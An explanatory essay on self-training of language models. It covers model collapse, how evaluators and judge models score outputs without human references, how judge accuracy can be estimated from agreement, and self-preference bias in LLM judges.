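# Judging a model's quality without human reference data, and what the evaluation signal does in self-training

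## How a model trains on its own output, and where judgement enters

Self-training means training a model on its own outputs, usually over several rounds and after some selection or scoring. Most of the work concerns language models, which assign a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, and produce text by drawing from those probabilities. Developers first train such a model on human-written text, then refine it with human answers and ratings. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to look beyond human data: expert annotation is expensive and hard to scale, and once a model approaches human level in some domain, human feedback may carry too little information to improve it further.

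A model can easily generate nearly unlimited output to train on, but some of it contains mistakes, and a model that trains on its own mistakes tends to make more of them. Self-training therefore needs an evaluator to separate the better outputs from the worse. The score or accept/reject decision that the evaluator passes to training is called the evaluation signal. The evaluator need not be the model itself. Yang and colleagues count a loop as self-improvement even if it includes outside checkers, reward models or a teacher model, as long as no person has to step in while it runs.

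### One question through the loop

Suppose a model is given this school arithmetic question: "Pencils come in boxes of 9. Maya buys 5 boxes and gives away 12 pencils. How many does she have left?" The answer is 33. One round of self-training on this question has four steps.

1. Generate. The model writes eight solutions. Each word is a random draw, so the solutions differ. Suppose five end in 33, two in 57 (they add the 12) and one in 2 (it adds 9 and 5).
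2. Evaluate. A program compares each final number with an answer key and gives 1 for a match, 0 otherwise.
3. Select or reward. The loop either discards the three wrong solutions or keeps all eight with their scores attached.
4. Update. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its probabilities, so that solutions like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The updated model then starts the next round.

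The second step relied on a reference, here an answer that a person had already worked out, and checked only the final number. One of the five accepted solutions might therefore contain two errors that cancel, such as "9 × 5 = 43, and 43 − 12 = 33", and the model would then train on bad arithmetic.

Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, measured how checking solutions affects self-training. In each of five rounds, a model with four billion parameters wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 training problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems. The starting model solved about 80.5% of the test problems. When Zhang kept one random solution per problem without checking it, accuracy rose to 82.1% after one round, then fell to 73.2% by the fifth. Checking the final answer raised accuracy to 86.6% in the third round, after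 which it slipped to 85.8%. With a stricter check that also recomputed the arithmetic and looked for contradictions between steps, accuracy reached 91.0% and was still rising.

The unchecked run also trained on far less data than the run with the answer check (7,473 solutions in the first round, against 46,836), so the lack of a check may not explain the whole gap between them. The amount of data can't explain why the stricter rule gave better results, because it removed about a third of the solutions with correct answers and so left fewer examples to train on.

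### Two ways to update

The simpler update is fine-tuning on the accepted outputs. Training treats the five accepted solutions as if they came from a textbook, shifting the parameters to make each word more probable after the words before it. The three rejected solutions have no influence on the update.

Reinforcement learning uses the rejected ones too. In a common version, the loop subtracts the average reward of the group from each solution's own reward. Five solutions out of eight scored 1, so the average is 0.625. Each correct solution ends up at +0.375 and each wrong one at −0.625. The update is then

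change in parameters ∝ Σ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log p(yᵢ | x),

where x is the question, yᵢ a solution, rᵢ its reward, r̄ the average reward, and ∇ log p the direction in parameter space that makes the solution more probable. Outputs with above-average reward gain probability and the others lose it. If all eight solutions are right, every difference is zero and the question teaches nothing, whereas fine-tuning would carry on training on all eight.

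Neither update contains any notion of a correct answer. The pencil solution with the two cancelling slips gets the same +0.375 as a sound one. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that reward maximisation defines a "good model" by the particular reward, and that a model that earns a high reward need not match the process that generated the real data. They prefer to study accept/reject filtering, partly because a reliable yes or no is easier to get than a reliable score for the quality of an image or an essay.

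### Who or what evaluates

The evaluators in use fall into a few kinds.

- Human labels: people rate, rank or correct outputs.
- Rule-based programs: an answer key, a set of tests for computer code, a proof checker.
- Trained reward models: networks fitted to past human ratings, which predict the rating a new output would get.
- Judge models: general language models that grade outputs according to written instructions.
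- The model itself, which grades its own outputs or takes a majority vote among its answers.

Well-known self-training methods differ mainly in how they select which outputs to keep. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, describes how STaR, an early self-training method for reasoning, keeps solutions with the correct final answer, while Anthropic's Constitutional AI filters outputs by how well they follow written principles. It also warns that biases may grow when one model both generates and judges. Another survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), sorts self-improvement loops by whether a person takes part, reviews a machine-produced signal, or is absent. It concludes that self-training works where answers are checkable, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they are not.

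### Retraining with no evaluator

Without evaluation and selection, the loop consists only of generating and updating. For a simple enough model, statisticians can calculate exactly what happens. The usual choice is a normal distribution, or bell curve, which is fully described by its mean (its centre) and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean). The first curve has variance σ². Each round draws n numbers from the current curve, then uses their mean and their average squared distance from that mean as the mean and variance of the next curve. The old numbers are discarded before the next round.

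The curve gets narrower, and the cause is the fitting. Measured from the true centre, the squared distance of the n numbers averages σ². The fit, however, measures from the sample's own mean, which lies closer to the numbers that happened to come up. That sample mean misses the true centre by an average squared distance of σ²/n, and exactly this amount drops out of the fitted variance:

expected new variance = σ² − σ²/n = σ²(1 − 1/n).

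*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) derives the same factor for bell curves in any number of dimensions. With n = 100, each round reduces the expected variance by 1%, so after 100 rounds it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original. After 500 rounds it is less than 1%.

The textbook correction for this bias is to divide by n − 1 instead of n when averaging the squared distances. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that, with this correction, the expected mean and variance of the next curve equal those of the current one. The loop still fails because each round starts from the latest curve, not the original. An error in round 3 therefore carries into round 4, and nothing pulls later curves back toward the original.

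*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the variance of a single run still goes to zero with probability one, even though the average variance across runs stays constant. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor whose average is 1. For example, if the factor is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance, one round of each multiplies the variance by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The variance therefore shrinks in most runs, while a few runs with very large variance keep the average constant.

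The fitted mean also drifts. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) treat retraining as a random walk whose step size depends on the sample size. If the variance is fixed at 1 and only the mean is refitted, the expected squared error after T fits to samples of size n is T/n. After 100 fits to 100 numbers each, the mean is typically off by about one standard deviation. If the sample instead starts at size n and doubles every round, the expected squared error never exceeds 2/n.

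The spread vanishes slowly when samples are large. Suresh and colleagues find that it takes roughly n rounds, where n is the sample size, and real training sets are very large. They also analyse a model that represents only word frequencies. If a word is missing from one round's sample, this model can never produce it again, so rare words tend to disappear first. A word that occurs λ times in the original text survives k rounds with probability at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). After ten rounds, this lower bound is about 39% for a word that occurred five times and over 99.99% for one that occurred a hundred times.

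### The history of "model collapse"

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made this problem widely known. It defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which generated data pollute the training set of the next generation. In early collapse, the model loses the tails of the distribution, meaning its improbable events. In late collapse, it converges to a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original and often has much less variety. Besides the sampling error in the bell-curve example, the paper identifies two other sources of error: a model too limited to represent the data, and a training procedure that fails to find the best fit.

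Their language-model experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and a collection of Wikipedia text. After fine-tuning on the real text, the model continued every 64-token block of it with 64 tokens of its own (a token is a word or piece of a word). The next generation trained on the resulting artificial dataset, which was the same size as the original, and the process repeated. With none of the original text kept, they reported a loss in performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points"; perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. With a random 10% of the original kept, performance degraded only slightly. Given a passage on medieval church towers, the first model wrote about church architecture, while the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

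Part of that decline may come from their use of beam search to generate text. Beam search looks for high-probability continuations, so unusual phrasing was at a disadvantage even before any sampling error.

A larger objection concerns the data that each round throws away. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data with adding to it. In linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy points, replacement multiplies the first-round error by the number of rounds. If the data accumulate, the multiplier is instead

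1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

where n now counts rounds. This sum never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64. After ten rounds the error is 10 times the first-round error under replacement and 1.55 times under accumulation. The reason is dilution: the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the pool, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues then trained small language models, of 9 to 125 million parameters, on a set of simple children's stories. Error on held-out stories rose from round to round when new synthetic data replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when it was added to the earlier data. The larger dataset explains only part of this difference, because error still rose, though more slowly, when a purely synthetic dataset grew to the same size. The results were similar for a model that generates molecular shapes. Accumulation helped less with images of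 faces, where error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared.

*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) counts eight definitions of collapse in the literature and argues that many prominent papers unrealistically assume developers delete all earlier data after each round. Keeping that data makes a large difference for the bell curve. Turgeman and Tirer prove that when data accumulates, the expected variance never falls below a fraction 1 − 2/n of its true value, where n is the number of real samples at the start. With 100 real samples, that minimum is 98%, whereas replacing the data each round leaves 37% after 100 rounds.

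The alarming version of collapse therefore depends on a practice that developers can avoid, but accumulating data still leaves a bounded error. In the regression formula of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the model permanently retains all the noise from the first round, half the noise from the second, a third from the third, and so on. On average it ends up somewhat worse than a model fitted to the real data alone. A run can land closer to the truth by chance, with odds that Xu and colleagues calculate, but the procedure does not favour that outcome. Accumulation slows the model's drift until it stops, wherever the model happens to be, and returning it to the truth takes fresh real data or some form of selection.

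A model can generate good answers without giving them the highest probability. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a network to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices, a task where a program can check every answer. At least one of 50 candidate answers was within 1% of the truth in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate to which the network gave the highest probability was that close in only 19.2%. In this task and in news summarisation, filtering the data with an imperfect verifier prevented the collapse that occurred with unfiltered data.

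Yi and colleagues saw the same contrast in an image model that started from 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of retraining on its own filtered output, the model drew clear digits, whereas without the filter its output degenerated. They also prove, for linear regression, that filtered retraining converges in the long run to the verifier's belief, even if that belief is wrong. Without a filter, nothing steers the model towards a target. If an evaluator is to do the steering, what can it base its scores on when nobody has the right answer, and what will those scores steer the model towards?

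## What "quality" means, and where human judgement remains in a score without references

How an evaluator steers a model depends on what its scores measure, and "quality" can mean at least three things. One is similarity to human data, where the model should produce what people produce, in the same proportions. Another is correctness on a task, such as getting a sum right or writing a program that works. A third is preference, where people, or a model trained to imitate them, like the output better than the alternatives.

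The pencil question shows the difference between them. Suppose that of 100 schoolchildren, 80 give the correct answer, 33, while 15 answer 57 and 5 write something else. A model that imitates the children perfectly is wrong 20% of the time, while one that always answers 33 is always correct but imitates them poorly. A teacher may also prefer one solution that reaches 33 over another because it explains the subtraction.

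### Reward at its maximum, variety gone

Self-training can reach one of these targets while moving away from another. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved this for a loop based on image generators such as Midjourney, which offers four pictures per request and lets the user pick one to enlarge. In their model the generator draws K outputs, a user picks one, and the next generator trains only on the picks. Each output x has a reward r(x) and a weight w(x) = e^r(x). The user picks it with probability

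w(x) / (sum of the weights of all K outputs).

When K is very large, one round simply multiplies each output's probability by its weight and rescales the results to add up to 1. After t rounds,

pₜ(x) ∝ p₀(x) · w(x)ᵗ.

Suppose a generator draws dogs, cats and birds equally often, and their weights are 3, 2 and 1. After one round the shares are 50%, 33% and 17%. After five rounds they are 88%, 12% and 0.4%, and after ten, dogs make up 98%. The preference behind this is mild, since a user who sees one dog and one cat still picks the cat 40% of the time.

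The average weight rises from 2 to 2.33 in the first round. In general the new average is the old average plus variance/average, here 2 + (2/3)/2, so the loop improves only as long as its outputs differ in reward. For any K of at least 2, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average weight rises each round by at least

(K − 1)/K × variance / highest weight.

The average can't exceed the highest weight, so the gains must shrink to zero, and the variance with them. Only outputs with the highest reward remain. The theorem assumes that each generator fits its training distribution perfectly, which preserves the variety among those outputs. With finite samples, the narrowing described in the previous section would reduce that variety too.

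They also ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Each round produced 50,000 pictures and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the picture showed an airplane, the generator collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it found most likely. This reward didn't specify a class, but the class shares grew increasingly unequal because classifiers give some classes higher probabilities than others. Training on two parts real pictures to one part selected pictures kept the shares roughly equal, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

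Whether the dog generator has collapsed depends on the definition of collapse. *Position* groups eight definitions from 28 papers into three families: growing error on real data, a change in the distribution's shape (such as a loss of variance or rare events), and a decline in the value of additional data. All of them use real data as the standard, so they measure likeness to it. The dog generator has collapsed under the "collapsing variance" definition, even though it is close to perfect by its users' reward.

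The definitions also conflict. In one experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had grown at all. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same figure that the model had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped growing. Xu and colleagues would judge single runs instead of averages, since a developer trains a large model only once. They say a model collapses if it almost certainly ends up at least some fixed distance from the truth after endless rounds, however large the samples.

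### Where people come in

An evaluator that uses no reference can still depend on people. Human judgement can enter at three points:

- at scoring, when a person rates the output or a program compares it with a person's answer;
- in building the evaluator, when developers fit it to human ratings or human text;
- in choosing the task or rule, when someone decides what counts as winning, which theorem needs a proof, or which tests a program must pass.

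| Evaluator | At scoring | In building the evaluator | In choosing the task or rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of a game | none | none | the rules, plus a few conventions |
| Proof checker | none | none | the logic and the formal statement |
| Translation metric without references | none | human ratings | the source text and target language |
| Judge model with a rubric | none, or nearly none | human text and ratings | the rubric |

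AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, depends least on people. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues started it from random parameters and gave it no human games. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and a forecast of the result. A search of 800 simulations turns these into better move probabilities, and the program plays both sides this way. At the end of the game, the rules give a score of −1, 0 or +1, and training adjusts the network to forecast that score and to match the search's move probabilities. After nine hours and 44 million games of chess against itself, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, winning 28 and drawing 72.

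No person judged any of AlphaZero's training moves. People supplied the rules and a few conventions. Chess and shogi games that ran too long counted as draws, and Go games that the program cut off were scored under one particular code of Go rules. Apart from such conventions, the evaluator can't be wrong about who won, because the rules define winning. AlphaZero could therefore train against it indefinitely without being misled. Its target was correctness rather than likeness to human play, although it did find the twelve most popular human chess openings by itself.

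A proof checker comes close to this. Lean, a language for writing mathematics, includes a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. But a person or model must first write the theorem in Lean, and the checker can't test whether it matches what they meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (such as an interval with its endpoints) attains its maximum. If the Lean version omits the requirement that the set contain at least one point, it is false. If it swaps the order of "there is an x" and "for every y", it only means that for each y some x has a value at least as high, which is trivially true (take x = y), and Lean will accept a proof of it.

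Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had a model-based agent translate 227 university-level statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well formed, but two judge models accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers checked all 67 translations that Lean accepted and the judges rejected, and confirmed 54 as real errors. Most of the agent's gain in well-formed statements came from reading Lean's error messages and trying again, but nearly half of that gain was rejected as unfaithful. Newer models do much better. Without any tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each reached 83% acceptance, and a review attributed only 4 of their 54 rejections to translation errors.

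Once people have checked a statement, nobody needs to judge its proofs. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, each of which a human reviewer must approve. When mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomials, a formal proof confirmed it, using the statement already in the collection. People still have to maintain the statements, and contributors have corrected 291 that did not capture the intended mathematics. Automated provers helped find such errors, since a suspiciously easy proof or disproof often points to a badly written statement.

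Translation metrics that need no reference score a translation using only the source text. Human judgement enters when the metric is built, since these metrics are usually neural networks trained on past human ratings. In *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) used three of them to choose among machine translations of 3,277 documents. A language detector flagged the chosen translation as being in the wrong language for 154 documents, nine of them mistakenly. Of 198 documents meant to be translated into Kazakh, 51 came out in Russian, most of it fluent enough to resemble human writing even though it failed the task. Kanojia and colleagues fixed this by penalising translations in the wrong language, which enforced a requirement that people had set when they chose the task and that the metrics had failed to enforce. They then used the previous year's human ratings of 25,824 translations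 to decide how much to trust each metric.

When a judge model scores outputs with a rubric (a written list of criteria), human judgement enters through the model's training data, which contain human text and usually human ratings, and through the rubric, which someone has to write. For example, physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. A rubric written for a single conversation is close to a reference answer, so there is no sharp line between choosing a rule and scoring an output.

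Models can write rubrics too, but much of the useful information seems to come from people. In *RubricBench* (2026), two human evaluators picked the better of two responses in 100 cases. They were right 92.0% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61.0% with model-written ones, where guessing would give 50%. Better methods narrow the gap. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used attempted solutions to help build rubrics for spreadsheet tasks. A judge using these rubrics passed 29.5% of wrong outputs, against 42.6% with a rubric that a model wrote from the task alone. However, the rubric writer also saw how the benchmark's finished spreadsheet differed from the starting one, so the method still used a reference.

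In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tried to improve rubrics without human labels. Five judge models scored news summaries, and an editor model rewrote the criteria on which they disagreed most. Agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change (−0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). The clearer wording led the judges to interpret the rubric more like each other, but not more like the experts. Some judges also hardly follow the rubric. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), reversing a criterion reversed the verdict in fewer than a third of cases.

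### Is "reference-free" ever "human-free"?

These cases suggest a general argument that a score without references always contains human judgement:

1. A reference-free evaluator scores an output without comparing it with a human answer or rating for the same question.
2. To score anything, it must apply a criterion that puts some outputs above others.
3. The criterion comes either from people who wrote it down, as rules, tests or rubrics, or from training on human ratings or text.
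4. Either way, human judgement helped to decide which outputs score highest.
5. So a reference-free score is not human-free.

The first premise is a definition and the second is hard to deny, but the third is doubtful. A stopwatch can score programs by their speed, and a program can score answers by how often the model repeats them. Neither criterion was learned from human ratings or consists of anyone's opinion about good answers. Somebody did choose speed or repetition as the criterion, but counting that choice as human judgement saves the argument only by making it trivial. Somebody also chose the scale on a thermometer, and nobody concludes that temperature readings contain human judgement in any interesting sense.

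The fourth premise has a similar weakness, because "helped to decide" can mean very different things. The people who settled the rules of chess did not judge AlphaZero's moves, whereas the raters behind a translation metric judged actual translations, so a bias they shared can reappear in every score the metric gives.

A more useful test is to ask how human mistakes would affect the scores. If every grandmaster is wrong about an opening, AlphaZero's results stay the same. If every mathematician believes a false conjecture, Lean will still accept a disproof, but an error in the formal statement affects the score of every attempt. If raters undervalue plain wording, a metric trained on their ratings will probably score it too low as well. The argument therefore has force for learned evaluators, limited force for proof checkers, and almost none for games.

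### Human references go wrong too

Human judgement is still an imperfect standard, and a wrong answer key directly rewards wrong solutions. If the key to the pencil question listed 57, two of the eight solutions would score 1 and the average reward would be 0.25. Each solution that wrongly added the 12 would get +0.75, and each correct one would get −0.25.

Such errors turn up even in carefully built collections. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that some problems in a standard benchmark of formal mathematics had wrong or missing solutions. Of the 227 textbook statements that Zhang and colleagues used, 18 were false as written or had lost necessary context. Hasanbeig and colleagues audited 19 spreadsheet tasks where attempts by several models had led to changes in the rubric, and found that the reference solution was wrong in 11. This is not an estimate of the usual error rate, because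 the tasks were singled out for disagreement between the models and the rubric, and the auditors were AI agents.

Sometimes a question about quality has no single right answer. In *GrowLoop*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of experts to rate how human-like a chatbot's replies were, and the experts were unanimous on only about half of them. One expert might find a short reply cold where another found it tactful. Lin and colleagues therefore require their judge model to match the experts only where the experts agree, and elsewhere to give a verdict that a reasonable person could hold. This avoids training on arbitrary majorities, but someone must then decide what is reasonable. The problem is smaller in mathematics, but it remains. When Zhang and colleagues' reviewers judged whether a Lean statement was faithful, pairs of reviewers agreed in 76% to 91% of cases.

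People also change their criteria as they read outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine professionals build automatic checks for a model that extracted names from 100 tweets. The participants chose criteria, marked outputs as good or bad, and saw how well the checks matched their marks. Five wanted new criteria when they met kinds of error they had not foreseen, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two had started with the rule that every extracted item must be a proper noun. After seeing the outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Another marked outputs as bad just to stay consistent with earlier marks.

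Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and conclude that nobody can fix the criteria completely before reading outputs. Their study was small, with one main task and sessions of about an hour. Someone who adds a criterion after an unforeseen error has probably learned what they wanted all along, but someone who relaxes "every" to "most" may have lowered the standard to what the model can do. Without an independent standard, it is hard to tell whether a person has clarified what they want or settled for less.

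Later work tries to use the first effect but also encounters the second. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds criteria during training as new weaknesses appear, including some against padding an answer with needless detail. Hasanbeig and colleagues illustrate why this helps, using the example of a request to add a column of totals to a spreadsheet. One attempt uses formulas and another uses fixed numbers. Both show the same totals, but only the formulas will update later, which a rubric writer may not think of before seeing both attempts. When Hasanbeig and colleagues revised rubrics after comparing attempts from three model families, the rubrics covered 48.6% of the fixes the benchmark required, up from 38.5%. Some revisions, though, accepted a mistake that all three models had made.

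If users' preferences change with the model's outputs, the reward in Ferbach and colleagues' loop is no longer fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses this case. The points where the loop can settle then change, and there is a risk of preference drift as well as a loss of variety.

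## Estimating quality without reference answers

If several judges mark the same answers and make their mistakes independently, we can estimate how accurate each judge is from their agreement, even without an answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, used this idea to estimate how often doctors erred when several had assessed the same patients and nobody knew the right assessment.

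### Accuracy from agreement

Suppose three judge models mark solutions to school problems, such as the pencil question, as right or wrong. Write +1 for "right" and −1 for "wrong", both for the verdict and for the truth. The verdict multiplied by the truth is then +1 when the judge is correct and −1 when it is mistaken. For a judge with accuracy p, this product averages

a = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

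which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a coin flip.

Without the key, nobody can measure a directly. But anyone can measure the agreement score m of two judges: the share of solutions on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. This equals the average product of their verdicts. If the judges err independently, and equally often on right and wrong solutions, the expected score is

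m₁₂ = a₁ × a₂.

The truth drops out because it enters the product twice, and both +1 and −1 give 1 when squared. Three judges form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknowns. Solving for the first judge gives

a₁ = √(m₁₂ × m₁₃ / m₂₃).

If the three judges have true accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, their values of a are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Judges 1 and 2 are both right on 56% of the solutions and both wrong on 6%, so they agree on 62% and disagree on 38%, which gives m₁₂ = 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24. The other two scores are m₁₃ = 0.12 and m₂₃ = 0.08. The formula then gives a₁ = √(0.24 × 0.12 / 0.08) = 0.6, which matches judge 1's true accuracy of 0.8.

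These estimates also show how to combine the verdicts. A majority vote of the three judges is right 78.8% of the time, slightly less often than judge 1 alone. If right and wrong solutions are equally common, the best weight for a judge with accuracy p is log(p/(1 − p)), which comes to 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41 here. Judge 1's weight is larger than the other two combined, so the best combined verdict is always judge 1's. Dawid and Skene's procedure finds such weights by estimating the likely truth about each item from the weighted verdicts, then re-estimating each rater's error rates from those likely truths, and repeating both steps until the estimates stop changing.

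*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) applied the same reasoning to a single model. It showed how to estimate the model's error on unlabelled data, even data very unlike its training set, if the input splits into three parts that are independent given the true label.

This method assumes that the judges do better than chance. Judges with accuracies of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would produce the same agreement scores as those in the example, so you can't tell from the scores alone whether the judges are mostly right or mostly wrong. The method also assumes that a judge is equally likely to err whichever answer is correct. If 90% of the solutions are wrong and three judges reject everything, they always agree, and the formula rates them 100% accurate when they are 90% accurate and have no skill. Dawid and Skene allow a rater's error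 rate to depend on the true answer, which helps with milder cases. The assumption that the judges' errors are independent causes more trouble.

### Shared mistakes

Suppose judges 1 and 2 now share more of their mistakes, so that both are wrong on 15% of the solutions instead of 6%. The three judges' true accuracies are still 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, but judges 1 and 2 now agree on 80% of the solutions, and m₁₂ rises from 0.24 to 0.6. The formula now gives a₁ = √(0.6 × 0.12 / 0.08) ≈ 0.95, which puts judge 1's estimated accuracy at about 0.97. The estimate for judge 2 rises from 0.7 to 0.82, and judge 3's falls from 0.6 to 0.56.

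The order of the judges is still correct. Dividing one estimate by the other shows why:

a₁ / a₂ = m₁₃ / m₂₃.

The comparison between judges 1 and 2 depends only on how often each agrees with judge 3, which shares no mistakes with either. But the ranking is also wrong if the two weaker judges are the ones that share mistakes. If judges 2 and 3 are both wrong on 22% of the solutions instead of 12%, m₂₃ rises to 0.48 and the estimated accuracies become 0.62, 0.99 and 0.74, which ranks judge 1, the best judge, last.

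Even dissimilar judges can share mistakes, because some questions are hard for everyone. Suppose every judge gets the easy half of a test right and guesses on the hard half, so each is 75% accurate. Any two judges always agree on the easy half and agree only by chance on the hard half. Every agreement score is therefore 0.5, and the formula estimates each judge's accuracy at about 85%.

Language models share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more correlated between models from the same company, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

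The translation work by Kanojia and colleagues shows how this affects a selection rule based on agreement. Besides the rule that had put 154 documents in the wrong language, they tried one that took the three top-ranked candidates for each document and kept the one that best matched the other two. This still left 87 documents flagged, because candidates in the same wrong language match one another. A majority vote has the same weakness when used as a training reward.

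### Panels that weight their own judges

*CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) uses agreement among judges to help rank models without labels. The models in a pool write test questions, answer them and score each other's answers. Each judge's weight depends on its average agreement with the rest of the panel. Each question's weight depends on how much the models' scores on it differ, since a question that every model answers equally well doesn't help rank them.

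To check the method, they ranked thirteen models on science questions and reasoning problems with known answers. The rank correlation with true accuracy (1 means the same order) was 0.88 when every judge and question counted equally and 0.95 when both were weighted. Weighting only the judges gave 0.92 and weighting only the questions gave 0.94, so ignoring uninformative questions helped at least as much as identifying weak judges. When they added a judge that scored at random, the unweighted correlation fell to 0.85 while the weighted one stayed at 0.95.

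Apartsin and Aperstein found a much smaller benefit on 900 pieces of code and summaries, which they compared with reference texts. Four judges' scores correlated with similarity to the reference at between −0.04 and 0.31. The plain average of their scores correlated at 0.238, the agreement-weighted average at 0.246, and a version of Dawid and Skene's method at only 0.178. These correlations may be low partly because similarity to one reference text is a crude measure of a summary.

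Apartsin and Aperstein also tested how much bad judging the weights can withstand. Six judges that scored at random hardly affected the weighted result, because random scores don't agree with the other judges' scores or with each other. But when five judges shared a systematic error and four were competent, the five received all the weight and inverted the ranking. They conclude that a panel should draw its judges from different companies, whose models are unlikely to share a bias. Given the findings of Kim and colleagues, that safeguard is weaker than it sounds, at least for the strongest models.

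One of the *CoEval* experiments also suggests that judges can agree and still be wrong. Judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave identical verdicts on all 573 short answers to science questions. Apartsin and Aperstein interpret this as independent convergence on the truth. But the verdicts' correlation with the answer key was 0.86, so some of them did not match the key. In each of those cases, either all three judges were wrong or the key was. The agreement formula would have rated each judge 100% accurate.

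Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, use comparisons instead of scores. In their model, judge k prefers an answer from model i to one from model j with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ))),

where s is a model's quality and γₖ is the judge's sensitivity to differences in quality. If the quality gap is 1, a judge with γ = 2 prefers the better model 88% of the time and a judge with γ = 0.2 only 55% of the time. A fitting procedure estimates all the qualities and sensitivities together from the judges' choices.

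On public benchmarks and a new dataset, accounting for differences between judges brought the rankings closer to human preferences than treating all judges alike. In simulations that treated judges alike, more data made the 95% confidence intervals less likely to contain the true quality, because they narrowed around a biased estimate. The judge-aware intervals still contained the true quality close to 95% of the time.

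The formula uses only differences in quality, so adding 10 to every model's quality changes no prediction. The comparisons can therefore rank models but can't show whether even the best one is any good. γ also doesn't measure correctness. Xu, Tan and colleagues note that it is relative to the ranking the procedure has learned. If all the judges favor long answers, length becomes part of what the procedure treats as quality, and the judge that favors them most may get the highest γ.

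### Do models favour their own output?

A judge can also make the same mistakes as the model it judges, most obviously when it judges its own output. Researchers call a judge's tendency to favour its own output self-preference, and measurements of it conflict.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own output, nine disfavoured it and three showed no measurable bias either way. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested judges that handle images as well as text, found self-preference in all of them, with and without reference answers. Most models in the Qwen family also favoured one another. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 rated its own texts 1.09 points above those of other models, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rated its own 0.90 points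 below. Apparent self-preference disappeared once the study controlled for other differences between the texts.

A raw gap of this kind can have several causes. A model may rate its own texts higher because they are better. It may also be a poor judge that accepts wrong answers from any model, including its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separated poor judging from true self-preference by using other models of similar ability as a baseline. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, this removed almost all of the measured self-preference on average, though not for every model. Measured self-preference fell from 54.1% to 20.0% for Qwen2.5-72B and from 30.6% to −5.1% for the small Llama-3.2 3B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, seven of the eleven models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

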